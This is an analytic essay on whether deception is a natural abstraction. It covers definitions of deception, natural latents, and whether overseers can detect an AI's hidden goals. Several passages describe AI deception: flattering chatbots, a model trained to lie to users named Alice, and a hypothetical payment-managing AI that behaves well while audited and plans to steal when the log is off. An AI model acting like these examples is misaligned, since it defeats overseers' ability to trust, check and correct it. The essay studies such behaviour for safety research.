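None of these accounts requires the sender to intend anything. On the *functional* view, a signal is deceptive if it misleads and the behaviour persists because it benefits the sender. The benefit requirement excludes accidents, as intention does in the traditional definition. A bird that mistakes a falling branch for a hawk may mislead the flock, but nothing reinforces the error.

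Functional definitions appeal to people who study language models because they avoid the dispute over whether models have intentions. Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) relied on behaviour alone for this reason, and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional account from research on animals.

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) offer perhaps the strongest argument that deception is a single kind. They point out that signalling games leave out some clear cases of deception. A stick insect deceives by looking like a stick, without sending a signal. People can also deceive with a true statement. If I know that you distrust me, I can tell you truthfully that a road is dangerous so that you will think it is safe.

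They define a trait as deceptive if its function is to give an observer a false representation, the same one that some model would produce, by partly copying that model. The stick insect copies a twig, and *Photuris* fireflies copy the flash of *Photinus* fireflies. Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship copied what an honest speaker would say. The definition excludes monarch and viceroy butterflies, which resemble each other and both taste unpleasant, because a bird that avoids either one has made no mistake.

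This definition covers a wide range of cases, but it relies heavily on the word "function". The function comes from natural selection in the insect's case and, Artiga and Paternotte suggest, may come from human intentions in Clinton's. The definition describes the effects that deceptive things share, but leaves open whether they have anything in common in how they work.

### A lasting disposition can be a natural latent

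A natural latent must account for the relationship between two observations (mediation), and each observation alone must be enough to reveal it (redundancy). A disposition to deceive could satisfy both conditions, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A speaker is equally likely to be deceptive or honest, which gives one bit of uncertainty. A deceptive speaker's statements are false 30% of the time and an honest speaker's 2% of the time. Once we know which type the speaker is, we learn nothing more about the next statement by checking this one, so the disposition mediates perfectly.

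Redundancy fails if each observation is a single statement. A checked statement turns out false 16% of the time, which raises the probability that the speaker is deceptive to 94%. The other 84% of the time it is true, and the probability falls only to 42%. Writing H(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes/no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the average that remains is

0.16 × H(0.94) + 0.84 × H(0.42) ≈ 0.88 bits.

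If each observation is now a batch of 50 checked statements, a deceptive speaker averages 15 false statements per batch and an honest speaker averages one. Each false statement multiplies the odds of deception by 0.30/0.02, or 15, and each true one multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. With five false statements, the odds are about five to one that the speaker is honest, while with six they are about four to one that the speaker is deceptive. Few batches fall near this boundary, so an observer who uses it to classify speakers misjudges fewer than one in a thousand. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over every possible number of false statements, is about 0.003 bits.

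Two such batches make the disposition an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then applies to the latent of any other mind that meets its conditions. Given that latent, the remaining uncertainty about the speaker's disposition is at most 0 + 2 × 0.003, or about 0.006 bits, so the latent almost completely determines the disposition. With single statements the bound would be about 1.75 bits, which is too loose to constrain a one-bit fact. Batches also work when deceptive speakers are rare. If only one speaker in a hundred is deceptive, the initial uncertainty is 0.08 bits, and a batch of 50 reduces it to about 0.0003 bits.

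A single lie isn't a natural latent across the same batches of statements. An observer can learn from a speaker's other statements that the speaker lies 30% of the time, but not whether one particular statement is a lie. An individual lie could still be a natural latent between other observations, such as a forged invoice and an accomplice's confession, if each alone is enough to reveal it.

The illustration makes the observer's task easy in several ways. It assumes that deceptive speakers lie often. If only 3% of their statements were false, a batch of 50 would leave about 0.96 bits of uncertainty, and the observer would need a far longer record. It also assumes that a speaker behaves consistently, which rules out a deceiver who behaves well when checked. And if the speaker lies mainly about money, the observer can learn that habit from a batch as well as the general disposition, so the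 disposition alone won't account for everything that two batches share.

More fundamentally, a false statement needn't be deceptive. A careless speaker who gets 30% of things wrong would produce the same batches, so the observer has so far found only unreliability. Under the functional definition, the observer could tell deception from carelessness by recording whom each error benefits. If a careless speaker's errors are equally likely to help or hurt the speaker, the chance that all 15 in a batch help is about one in 33,000. Such a batch would be unsurprising from a deceptive speaker. The pattern that distinguishes deception is thus a connection between a speaker's errors and interests, which an observer can find only by tracking both.

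The example also assumes two distinct types of speaker. If people's rates of self-serving falsehood varied smoothly from 0% to 30%, long records would reveal each person's rate, much as Carol's coin flips reveal the bias of her coin. Different minds could agree on the rates but disagree about how high a rate must be to count as "deceptive".

### One kind or several?

Mitchell's work on animals distinguishes levels of deception, which Smith and colleagues adapt for AI. *Passive* deception is a fixed feature that the animal can't turn off, like the stick insect's body. *Conditioned* deception, such as the opossum's playing dead, responds to circumstances but needs no idea of what anyone else believes. A dog may learn to whine at the door as though it needs the toilet, simply because whining has led to playtime in the garden. For Smith and colleagues, this category includes a language model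 that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. *Tactical* deception occurs because of its expected effect on another mind. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold, and wouldn't bother if the opponent had seen the cards.

An observer can sometimes tell a conditioned habit from tactical deception by changing what the audience believes. If the dog's owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, that suggests a conditioned habit. A tactical deceiver would be more likely to try something else. Knowing the level of deception therefore helps an observer predict behaviour that they couldn't predict from the label "deceptive" alone.

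Suppose that each batch of 50 statements in the earlier calculation includes some made to trusting listeners and some to sceptical ones. A reflexive deceiver lies to both groups, while a tactical one lies only to the trusting. This difference shows up in both batches, so someone who already knows that the speaker is deceptive can still learn from the first batch how the lies in the second will be distributed. "Deceptive" therefore no longer mediates between the batches, and the natural latent is now a finer variable that separates honest, reflexively deceptive and tactically deceptive speakers.

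The population-level pattern isn't uniform either. Artiga and Paternotte note that harmless animals that copy dangerous ones tend to lose their protection as they become common, and that the dangerous species may evolve to look different from them. Twigs don't evolve in response to stick insects, so one of the standard examples of passive deception lacks the dependence of false signals on honest ones, which was the best evidence for a general pattern in the fireflies.

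The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, suspects that there may be "no neat, unitary concept" behind our judgements of what is deceptive. Smith and colleagues similarly doubt that the levels have much in common internally. By default, they expect the lower levels to depend on separate, special-purpose mechanisms.

On balance, the case that any observer would pick out deception is stronger for tactical deception than for everything that people call deceptive. Tactical deceivers adjust to what their audience believes and wants, so an observer can use the same few facts to predict their behaviour at the poker table and in a fraudulent sale. Other kinds of deception have less in common. Knowing how opossums play dead, for example, is very little help in understanding how stick insects deceive predators.

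Even for tactical deception, the argument from prediction applies only to observers with varied experience. A system that watched only fireflies could predict them well with a concept of *Photuris* hunting flashes, and would gain nothing from a category that also included bluffing. A system trained on human writing, however, encounters deceit in business, war, romance and card games, where one concept can replace many local rules. That writing also describes how deceivers treat trusting and sceptical victims, which gives the system a reason to distinguish tactical liars from reflexive ones.

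## Does the boundary of "deception" depend on human values?

People planning a surprise party track their friend's beliefs as carefully as a fraudster tracks a victim's. Both deceive tactically, yet many people would hesitate to put them in the same category. If they hesitate because the party harms nobody, then the human concept of deception partly reflects what people care about, and a mind that cared about other things might draw the boundary elsewhere.

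### Six hard cases

Under the traditional definition, deceivers must intend to cause a belief that they know or believe to be false. They can do this without saying anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Some philosophers have widened the definition to include preventing someone from gaining a true belief, or knowingly letting someone keep a false one. Others object that this confuses deceiving people with keeping them ignorant, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. For language models, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts deliberate attempts to conceal facts as deception if the aim is to create or maintain a false belief.

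*Functional* definitions, like those for animal signals, require a benefit to the deceiver instead of an intention to deceive. Kenton et al. adapted one for AI, and Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares it with several alternatives. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal, or to the absence of one, in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate under some condition that doesn't hold.

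*Behavioural* definitions rely on what a system does. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) counts an AI system as deceptive if it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. The paper's examples include a poker program that bluffed opponents into folding and chatbots that agree with whatever users think.

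The table below applies the three definitions to six cases, assuming that the deceiver succeeds and, for the behavioural definition, regularly acts this way.

| Case | Intentional | Functional | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misleading truth*: a philosopher with a doctorate books a table as "Dr." to pass for a wealthy physician | Yes | Yes, if it brings better service | Yes |
| *Telling omission*: a manager lets colleagues believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, knowing that the board forced the resignation | Only on wider versions | If the silence benefits the manager | No, because the story caused the belief |
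| *White lie*: a guest praises a bad dinner | Yes | If the guest benefits | Yes |
| *Flattery*: a chatbot endorses a user's mistake because training rewarded agreement | Only if the chatbot intends to mislead | If reward counts as a benefit | Yes |
| *Surprise party*: friends invite someone to a "quiet dinner" | Yes | If the friends benefit | Yes |
| *Negotiator's silence*: a seller doesn't reveal the lowest acceptable price | Only on the widest versions | Only if the buyer takes the silence to mean something false | No |

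The misleading truth is the only case on which the definitions almost fully agree. Some disagreements about the other cases are factual, such as whether a chatbot has intentions, but others are about which effects and duties matter.

An outright falsehood may not deceive anyone. If two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits, and each knows that the other does, neither is fooled when the other says, "That is the highest I can go." The philosopher Thomas Carson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that such a statement isn't even a lie, because in that setting neither negotiator is guaranteeing that it is true.

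Definitions written for regulators and auditors often build in a judgement about what matters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a definition that applies only if the false impression is likely to cause significant harm, which would exclude surprise parties and most white lies. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, drops intent because auditors can't see it in a transcript, and defines deception as "material conversational misrepresentation". An auditor then has to decide which misrepresentations are material. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) ties a related concept to how far one party depends on the other for knowledge. By that standard, an omission might count as a betrayal if it came from someone's doctor but not from a rival bidder.

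### Does a sincere mistake count?

Tarsney proposes that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move listeners' beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning after they had seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to think about it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a car is the safest in its class, and would settle on 70% under semi-ideal conditions. An advert that raises the buyer's estimate to 80% isn't deceptive, because it brings the estimate closer to 70%. An advert that raises it to 95% is deceptive even if every word is true, because the estimate ends up further from 70% than it started.

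Tarsney chose this standard partly to rule out paternalism. An AI system might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. This wouldn't count as deception if deception meant leading people away from the truth. Tarsney wants it to count, because otherwise developers or regulators could have AI systems promote whatever beliefs they themselves consider rational. Tarsney also wants stricter standards for AI than for people. We tolerate lawyers who overstate their confidence in a client, because we expect it and can allow for it. Equally mild deception by an AI system could do more harm, since the system can produce far more of it and people may come to trust the system blindly. These arguments concern what we should protect, so an observer who didn't share that aim would have no reason to accept the boundary.

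Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a minimal condition for being capable of deception. The system must be able to cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, through behaviour that occurs because that effect serves its goals. A "goal" here is anything useful to attribute to the system to explain and predict its behaviour.

Thormann objects that both accounts count sincere mistakes as deception. In one example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday because her phone shows the wrong date. John mocks her for getting the day wrong, so she shows him the phone to make him stop, and he comes to believe her. Mary has moved John away from the belief he would hold with full information, because convincing him served her goal of not being mocked. Her behaviour fits both accounts, but she made an honest mistake. Similarly, a language model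 might learn from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, repeat it to a user, and link to a forum post as evidence.

Thormann's own definition of strategic deception requires the system to represent a claim as false, and to act because it "desires" the listener to believe the claim and "believes" that its behaviour will achieve this. Belief and desire are used in a deliberately thin sense, to mean internal states that can combine in different ways to produce different behaviour, where that behaviour is suited to bringing about the desired result if the belief is true. By this standard a thermostat has beliefs and desires about temperature, but it can't deceive anyone because it has none about what others believe.

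Thormann disagrees with Tarsney and Dung less than it first appears. Thormann acknowledges that neither set out to define strategic deception, and that Dung already gives more weight to a system's beliefs where it has them. Tarsney is mainly concerned with the effect on listeners, since a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Thormann agrees, but argues that a system that tracks its listeners' beliefs is more likely to succeed, so the narrower definition would raise fewer false alarms.

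Thormann's distinction between deception and error doesn't depend on human values. If someone corrects the date on Mary's phone, she will stop insisting that it is Tuesday, but a deceiver who already knew the date would have no new reason to stop. An observer who didn't care about honesty would still need the distinction to predict what each will do next.

### Humean degrees of freedom

A concept has a *Humean degree of freedom* if its border depends on what the person using it cares about. Yudkowsky (2016) named the idea in an entry of the same title for Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. The name refers to David Hume, who argued that reason alone can't determine what to want. Yudkowsky's example is an "important impact on the world". Any action changes countless things, including the positions of air molecules, and which changes are important depends on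 one's preferences.

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* contrasts concepts that depend on values with those that depend only on facts. If a concept's border depends on general relativity, a sufficiently capable system will find a simple definition once it has learned the physics. But a concept whose border depends on values may have no simple definition, however much the system knows about its environment. The system also wouldn't necessarily acquire the missing values by improving itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and a system with different values would have just as little reason to adopt ours.

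Deception seems to have a factual core, which is causing a false belief for gain, and a border that depends on values. When someone pays a forged invoice, what the payer believed, whether it was true and who received the money are all matters of fact. The border depends on what people owe it to others to disclose. For example, a house seller might mention neither the cracked foundations nor the lowest price they would accept. In both cases the seller knows something the buyer doesn't and expects to profit from staying silent, but many people would call the silence about the foundations deceptive and the silence about the price ordinary bargaining.

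A buyer's false belief doesn't by itself explain why people think a seller should disclose cracks in the foundation but not the lowest price they would accept. Buyers usually assume that foundations are sound, so silence about the cracks leaves them with a false belief, while silence about the price may only leave them ignorant. But a buyer might also wrongly assume that the seller won't go below the asking price, and few people think the seller has a duty to correct that.

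The core also depends partly on values. Almost any statement leaves a listener wrong about something, as when a teacher gives beginners a simplified model of the atom, so a definition has to specify which errors count. "Gain" is also hard to define for an AI system. Kenton et al. propose inferring it from the system's training objective, or from the objectives suggested by its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow and thinks the alternative is nearly as difficult as attributing preferences to the system.

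### Observers with different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the much broader objection that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. The post describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid and flips squares between black and white. System A scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, while System B scores points for black squares in the central 4-by-4 block and white squares around the rim. Both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. A will probably form concepts of top and bottom, and B of centre and rim, although they see the same grid in the same way.

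Honeybees have a use for recognising the dance that means there is nectar 40 metres away, but people took years of study to understand it. If minds converge on the same concepts only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals, the natural abstraction hypothesis could become trivial.

In a reply to the post, one commenter agreed that the systems need similar surroundings but disagreed that they need similar goals. If highly capable systems with different goals failed to converge, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. A system could manage without natural abstractions only by using enormous resources, for example to simulate everything at the quantum level.

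Wentworth discussed a similar objection in a recorded conversation about gases. The other speaker suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be useless to someone who cared about the position of one particular molecule. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still summarise what that person could learn about the gas's later state from an ordinary observation, including where the molecule will be. When the other speaker objected that pressure gives no information about the molecule's position, Wentworth answered that, because of chaos, no other summary would do better unless the observer had measured the starting positions with extreme precision. An observer who cares about one molecule is therefore still limited by what their instruments can distinguish.

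The two agreed that natural abstractions therefore depend on an observer's senses and possibly on its goals. Wentworth expected these differences to matter less for capable systems. In a game that doesn't reveal how to win until late, a good player gathers resources and information that would help with many possible goals, and learns new concepts as needed. Wentworth expected dangerous AI systems to have this kind of general intelligence, and probably to keep track of the most general properties of humans.

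This reply works better for the core of deception than for its boundary. Systems with many different goals would benefit from knowing who is giving them false information. But nothing comparable to the chaos in a gas singles out a duty to mention cracked foundations. A commenter on the conversation wondered whether anyone except a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal. The human boundary of deception might likewise make sense only to those who accept the rules behind it.

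### Learning the border by predicting people

The commenter also pointed out that an AI system would learn concepts like "kosher" anyway if it needed to predict human behaviour. A butcher with Jewish customers has to know what they will eat, whatever the butcher believes. Another commenter applied this reasoning to the grid game by putting both systems on one board. A then has to learn the concepts of centre and rim to predict which squares B will flip, even though A's own score doesn't depend on them.

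Human values are facts about the world that help predict what people do. Buyers who discover that a seller hid cracked foundations may sue and warn their friends. Buyers who learn that the seller would have accepted less are more likely to wish they had bargained harder. The guest of honour at a surprise party usually laughs. People describe such reactions in court judgments, advice columns and novels. A language model trained to predict this writing will make fewer errors if it learns where people draw the boundary of deception, whether or not honesty is one of its goals.

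*Abstractions are not Natural* anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that it is misleading to say two systems naturally converge if one has to work to understand the other's concepts. That is a fair criticism of the claim that any mind would draw the boundary of deception where humans do. It matters less for language models, because predicting what people write is a large part of their training.

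A system that learns to predict people may still learn the wrong boundary for deception. In a discussion on Arbital, one contributor favoured building systems that defer to human judgements rather than working out the right settings in advance. Another doubted that it was enough to say "the AI will just predict that by modeling humans", because a system might learn a compact rule that matches human judgements throughout training and then fails in an unusual case.

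Victims react only to deception that they discover, so a system could predict their reactions well by learning which omissions lead to complaints. This rule would match the human concept of deception as long as victims eventually found out, but it would treat a perfectly concealed fraud as honest dealing. Novels and confessions help correct this because they describe deceivers whom nobody caught.

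Human writing also contains more than one view of what counts as deception. Philosophers who know the same examples still disagree about whether letting someone keep a false belief is deception, and negotiators accept conduct from each other that would outrage a patient if it came from a doctor. A system that predicts people well would learn where different people draw the line, so a researcher looking for the human concept of deception inside it would have to decide whose concept to look for.

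## Do an AI's own goals and plans fall within the hypothesis?

A system that learns from human writing what people count as deception has learned something about people. Overseers also want to know what the system itself is trying to achieve and whether it plans to behave differently when nobody is watching. The case for shared concepts is weaker here, because these goals and plans belong to the system, and overseers have to infer them from outside.

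### From electrons to "easy to understand"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that his views on AI differ from Eliezer Yudkowsky's mostly because Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right to reject it.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected an AI system's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours on purely predictive matters, and that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside one. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions and affordances (the things one can do with an object). For example, a person may treat a door handle as something to grip, while a system that runs the building's locks may treat the same door as an address to send commands to. He expected the least overlap for concepts that mix in facts about the AI's own internals.

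A *reflective concept* is one whose boundary depends on the internals of the mind that holds it. Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI system might have nothing that corresponds to human effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. Yudkowsky allowed that "easy to understand" might still be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI system. He also considered human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

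Someone in the discussion asked for more examples, and a commenter listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another commenter disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while someone who gives more weight to the law would say they had.

Another commenter argued that we can remove the reflective element by naming the speaker. "Appealing" then becomes "appealing to Maria", which is a fact about Maria that anyone can investigate. The commenter expected that they could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without using the mental machinery people use to reflect on themselves. This seems right, given enough evidence about the speaker. But language models have read a great deal about what people find easy or appealing, and people have no comparable evidence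 about a new AI system. Naming the speaker therefore helps AI systems learn our reflective concepts more than it helps us learn theirs.

### "My goal", "my overseer" and "I am deceiving"

"My overseer" is mostly about the environment. Whether someone can retrain a system or shut it down depends on passwords, contracts and off switches, which an outsider could check. It is harder to determine what "my" refers to. Wentworth pointed out on the AXRP podcast that no fundamental physical barrier separates an agent from its surroundings, so the boundary is itself an abstraction. A person's body makes one boundary obvious, but an AI system might identify with its weights file, one running copy or all the copies together. Someone who can stop one copy but can't delete the file would be its overseer in only some of these senses.

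The idea of what an overseer would approve of is less firmly grounded in the environment. One commenter argued that overseers' reactions keep the system's idea of approval accurate while they are present, but when they are absent, the system has to rely on its own extrapolation, which may be very different from what they would say. Another commenter thought this was just the familiar problem of generalising beyond the training data, and that someone could always be present. Constant supervision would help, but a system with a hidden plan would intend to act on it during any remaining gaps in supervision.

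"My goal" has an external part and an internal part. One example from the discussion was a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe. Its goal is about blue things, so it involves the robot only to the extent that the robot is blue. Many human goals are more reflective, such as being happy or having some control over one's future. But even for the robot, which goal it has is still a fact about its internals. The robot could also pursue the goal without having any concept of "my goal".

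There is some reason to expect that people could understand what an AI system's goals are about. Wentworth said on AXRP that an agent can influence distant parts of the world only through information that still carries over that distance, which is what natural abstractions summarise. A system whose goal is to have more computing power next year will have to deal with servers, money and electricity contracts, but can ignore the positions of individual air molecules. An overseer who saw its plan would probably recognise most of the parts. But the system could describe thousands of other plans in equally familiar terms, and the overseer needs to know which one it is following.

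Whether a system is deceiving someone also depends on facts both outside and inside the system. The listener's belief and whether it is true are external facts. Strategic deception differs from an honest mistake in that the system spoke in order to cause a false belief, which is a fact about its internals. The overseer and the system could therefore agree on every external fact about a conversation without the overseer knowing whether it was deceptive.

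### Predicting people is not predicting oneself

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that human values do depend on human internals, but so does human behaviour. Anything that predicts people well should therefore represent what they want, because modelling people as pursuing goals is efficient. The commenter extended this argument to ideals that people struggle to put into words. Knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes, and knowing what ideals people are trying to describe similarly makes it easier to predict their fumbling descriptions. Someone objected that people's professed values often differ from what they pursue. The commenter answered that professed values still help to predict behaviour, because people use them to understand themselves.

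People also care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict the rest of our values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. A system could predict everyday choices well but be wrong about values that rarely affect them.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple representation of human values. He compares these values to the branching patterns of trees. "Human" and "tree" are natural abstractions, and the information they summarise includes values and branching patterns, respectively.

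In a later comment, Wentworth described the 70% estimate differently, as the probability that both the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the things humans care about are natural abstractions. Wentworth had since raised it to at least 85%. The things humans care about, such as trees and windows, are the inputs to our values. Wentworth was less certain that the values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures. Two people might share the concept of liberty, for example, but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety.

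Neither estimate is about an AI system's own goals. The commenter who expected AI systems to represent human values saw little reason for those representations to relate to the AI's values in a way we would like. Another comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* made a similar point about the concept "easy for a human to understand". Any mind that models people might need this concept, but an AI system would use it very differently than people do. A person uses "appealing" both to predict what friends will order and to choose lunch, whereas an AI system might use it only to predict people.

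The way language models learn also favours representing human goals over the model's own. Representing what people want helps a model predict almost every page of its training text, so the pressure to do so is strong and direct. That text may describe earlier AI systems, but it contains no record of what the new model will do after training, so any pressure to represent its own goals has to come from somewhere else.

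*Alignment By Default* shows how a system could understand human values and still not adopt them. If people then train the system further by rating its work, it could earn high ratings by using its representation of what people want, or by modelling the rating process itself, including the raters' mistakes. A capable system could have both concepts, and either could guide its behaviour. Even if the system has a simple representation of human values, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that this route would lead it to pursue them. If developers could keep adjusting their methods, he expected the main failure to be deception, in the loose sense that training would favour systems that seem to work properly over ones that do.

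### A plan that leaves no trace

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only if the two minds make the same predictions about the observables, and a hidden plan can easily break this condition. For example, an AI system that manages a company's payments might behave perfectly for a year while planning to steal money on the first night that the audit log is switched off. Let X₁ be its conduct while the log is on and X₂ its conduct on that night. The overseer might put the chance of theft at 1%, while the system, which knows its plan, puts it at 99%. They disagree about X₂, so the theorem doesn't apply.

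The overseer could instead choose observables on which the two minds agree, such as two separate months of logged payments. Both minds expect the payments to be correct, but the plan affects neither month, so the records don't reveal it. Neither choice of observables works, because the two minds agree only about conduct that doesn't reveal the plan.

This disagreement arises because the system has information the overseer lacks. We can set that aside by asking what each would predict about a randomly chosen system of the same type. If both predict that half of these systems have such a plan, they agree about X₁ and X₂, but redundancy still fails.

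In the earlier example, deceptive speakers made false statements 30% of the time and honest ones 2%, so a batch of 50 checked statements removed almost all of the one bit of uncertainty about a speaker's type. Suppose instead that deceptive speakers lower their rate to 2% whenever someone is checking. A false statement then multiplies the odds of deception by 0.02/0.02 and a true one by 0.98/0.98, so the odds never change and the full bit of uncertainty remains however many statements are checked. With two such batches, the theorem's bound is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 bits, which is too loose to constrain a one-bit fact.

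Pairing a checked batch with an unchecked one doesn't help. The unchecked batch would reveal the speaker's type almost perfectly, but the checked batch still leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it. The two batches are also statistically independent, so a mind needs no concept of the speaker's disposition to explain how they relate. Across two unchecked batches, the disposition is as good a natural latent as it was in the original example. An accomplice who saw both could share the concept with the speaker, but the overseer lacks access to those observations.

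Perfect concealment is a demanding assumption, however. Suppose that the overseer disguises some of the checks, and deceptive speakers fail to recognise one check in ten. They lie at their usual rate on those occasions, so the proportion of their checked statements that are false is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

A batch of 50 checked statements now leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and 1,000 leaves about 0.025. With enough data, the disposition is again close to a natural latent that the overseer can detect. But the method relies on the deceiver lying often. The payment system intends to steal only once, so a longer record won't help unless a disguised check happens to look like the opportunity it is waiting for.

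### Why a system might need a concept of its own goals

An AI system that acts in the world has a reason to model itself. If it books a hotel in Lisbon for Tuesday, it relies on itself to arrange the flight for Monday. If it hands half of a job to another copy of itself, or leaves notes for a later session that won't remember this one, it needs to anticipate what that copy or session will do. With a short description of its goal, it could predict many later actions that would take a lot of computation to work out individually. Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument that a predictor with limited capacity will tend to use compact summaries applies here.

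A system trained on human writing has already learned to predict people from their beliefs and goals, and reusing those concepts for itself would be efficient. "My goal" would then be the ordinary human concept of a goal applied to the system itself, and "I am deceiving" would use the ordinary concept of deception in the same way. This seems the most promising argument for a legible self-description.

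But a system can often find out what it will do more easily by just deciding. Someone choosing between tea and coffee doesn't usually consult a theory of their own tastes. The system needs a model of itself mainly when it can't make the decision now, as with choices that depend on later information or that another copy will make. Its self-model might also use unfamiliar categories. One commenter suggested that an AI system might think about electricity or computing threads where a person would think about how much willpower a task requires. Another suggested that even among people, an enlightened person may have no concept that matches everyone else's "I want". Only experiments on models' knowledge of themselves can show how far they reuse human concepts to model themselves.

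Other agents need to predict the system too, and a goal can be a useful summary for them even if the system has no concept of it. Wentworth's example on AXRP was the bacterium *E. coli*, which keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar around it is rising. When the concentration falls, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A biologist who knows only that *E. coli* seeks sugar can predict that a trayful of the bacteria will gather around a sugar cube, without following the molecules that track the concentration. Very different observers would find this summary useful, even though the bacterium presumably has no concept of its goal.

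Some systems that appear to pursue a goal don't have a single, stable one. Wentworth said on AXRP that financial markets needn't behave like one rational investor, though he had expected them to because they are so hard to exploit. Suppose the traders in a market hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google between them, and later hold 150 of each. The market might then trade the two stocks one for one or two for one, depending on which traders became richer in the meantime. No fixed set of preferences over shares predicts both outcomes. A team of AI agents with different aims might behave like this, in which case the team would have no single goal.

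Observers can converge only on goals that show up in a system's behavior. The payment system's customers, auditors and rivals might all agree that its goal is to pay bills accurately, and they would be wrong about what it will do when the log is off.

### Looking at activations instead of conduct

The theorem doesn't require the observables to be behaviour. An overseer can also record a network's activations and inspect its weights and stored notes. If the payment system will steal on a night when an honest system in the same situation wouldn't, its internal state must already be different, unless the difference in behaviour is due to chance. Let X₁ now be its complete internal state during the logged year, and let X₂ still be its conduct on the night without a log. X₁ contains the information that a theft is coming and X₂ reveals the theft, so the plan can be redundant again.

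The plan may still not be a natural latent, because a natural latent has to account for everything the internal state and the later conduct have in common, including the system's knowledge of the bank's software. A natural latent between the system's complete earlier and later states has to include everything that persists, which means billions of numbers in a network whose weights don't change after training. Such a latent would determine any lasting goal encoded in the weights, but it wouldn't separate that goal from everything else the network knows.

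The theorem is also about two minds that model the same thing, such as a person and an AI system that both model a gas. When the two are modeling the system's own plan, the system is itself the thing being modeled, and it needn't have any model of its own activations, just as people can have plans without knowing which of their neurons are firing. If the theorem guarantees agreement about the plan, the agreement is between outside observers, such as two research teams that study the same network and make the same predictions about it. That would be enough for an overseer, who wants to detect the plan whether or not the system can describe it.

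The information could still be hard to detect, because it could be as unreadable as the scrambled messages discussed earlier. Wentworth said on AXRP that a system could encrypt everything internally and still behave optimally. He expects real training to favour natural abstractions anyway, because it selects for strategies that keep working when the data change a little. This is a conjecture about learning and not part of the theorem.

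The plan might also not exist yet. The payment system could have learned only a general tendency to take whatever it can get when no log is running. Nothing in its activations would then refer to theft until the night of the theft. An overseer who searched the previous year's activations for an intention to steal would find nothing, even though the weights had made the theft likely all along.

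## Must a model that deceives contain an internal state that stands for deceiving?

An overseer who searches a network for an intention to deceive assumes that the network contains one. This assumption could fail for the payment system, for example, because its plan might not exist until the night of the theft. But even while a system is deceiving someone, it may have no internal variable that stands for deceiving.

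### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do, using a chess-playing computer as his example. Someone could work out the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett calls this last method the *intentional stance*. We attribute beliefs and desires to the system and expect it to act rationally given them. According to his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that we can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

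Someone using the intentional stance can see patterns that a physicist could miss. Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A human hears a woman on the phone ask her husband to buy wine before he brings his boss home, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian, who has to trace the particles to get the same answer, would find the human's success miraculous. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's description of such patterns as absorbing physical variations that "might as well be considered random". This is close to Wentworth's account of temperature in a gas.

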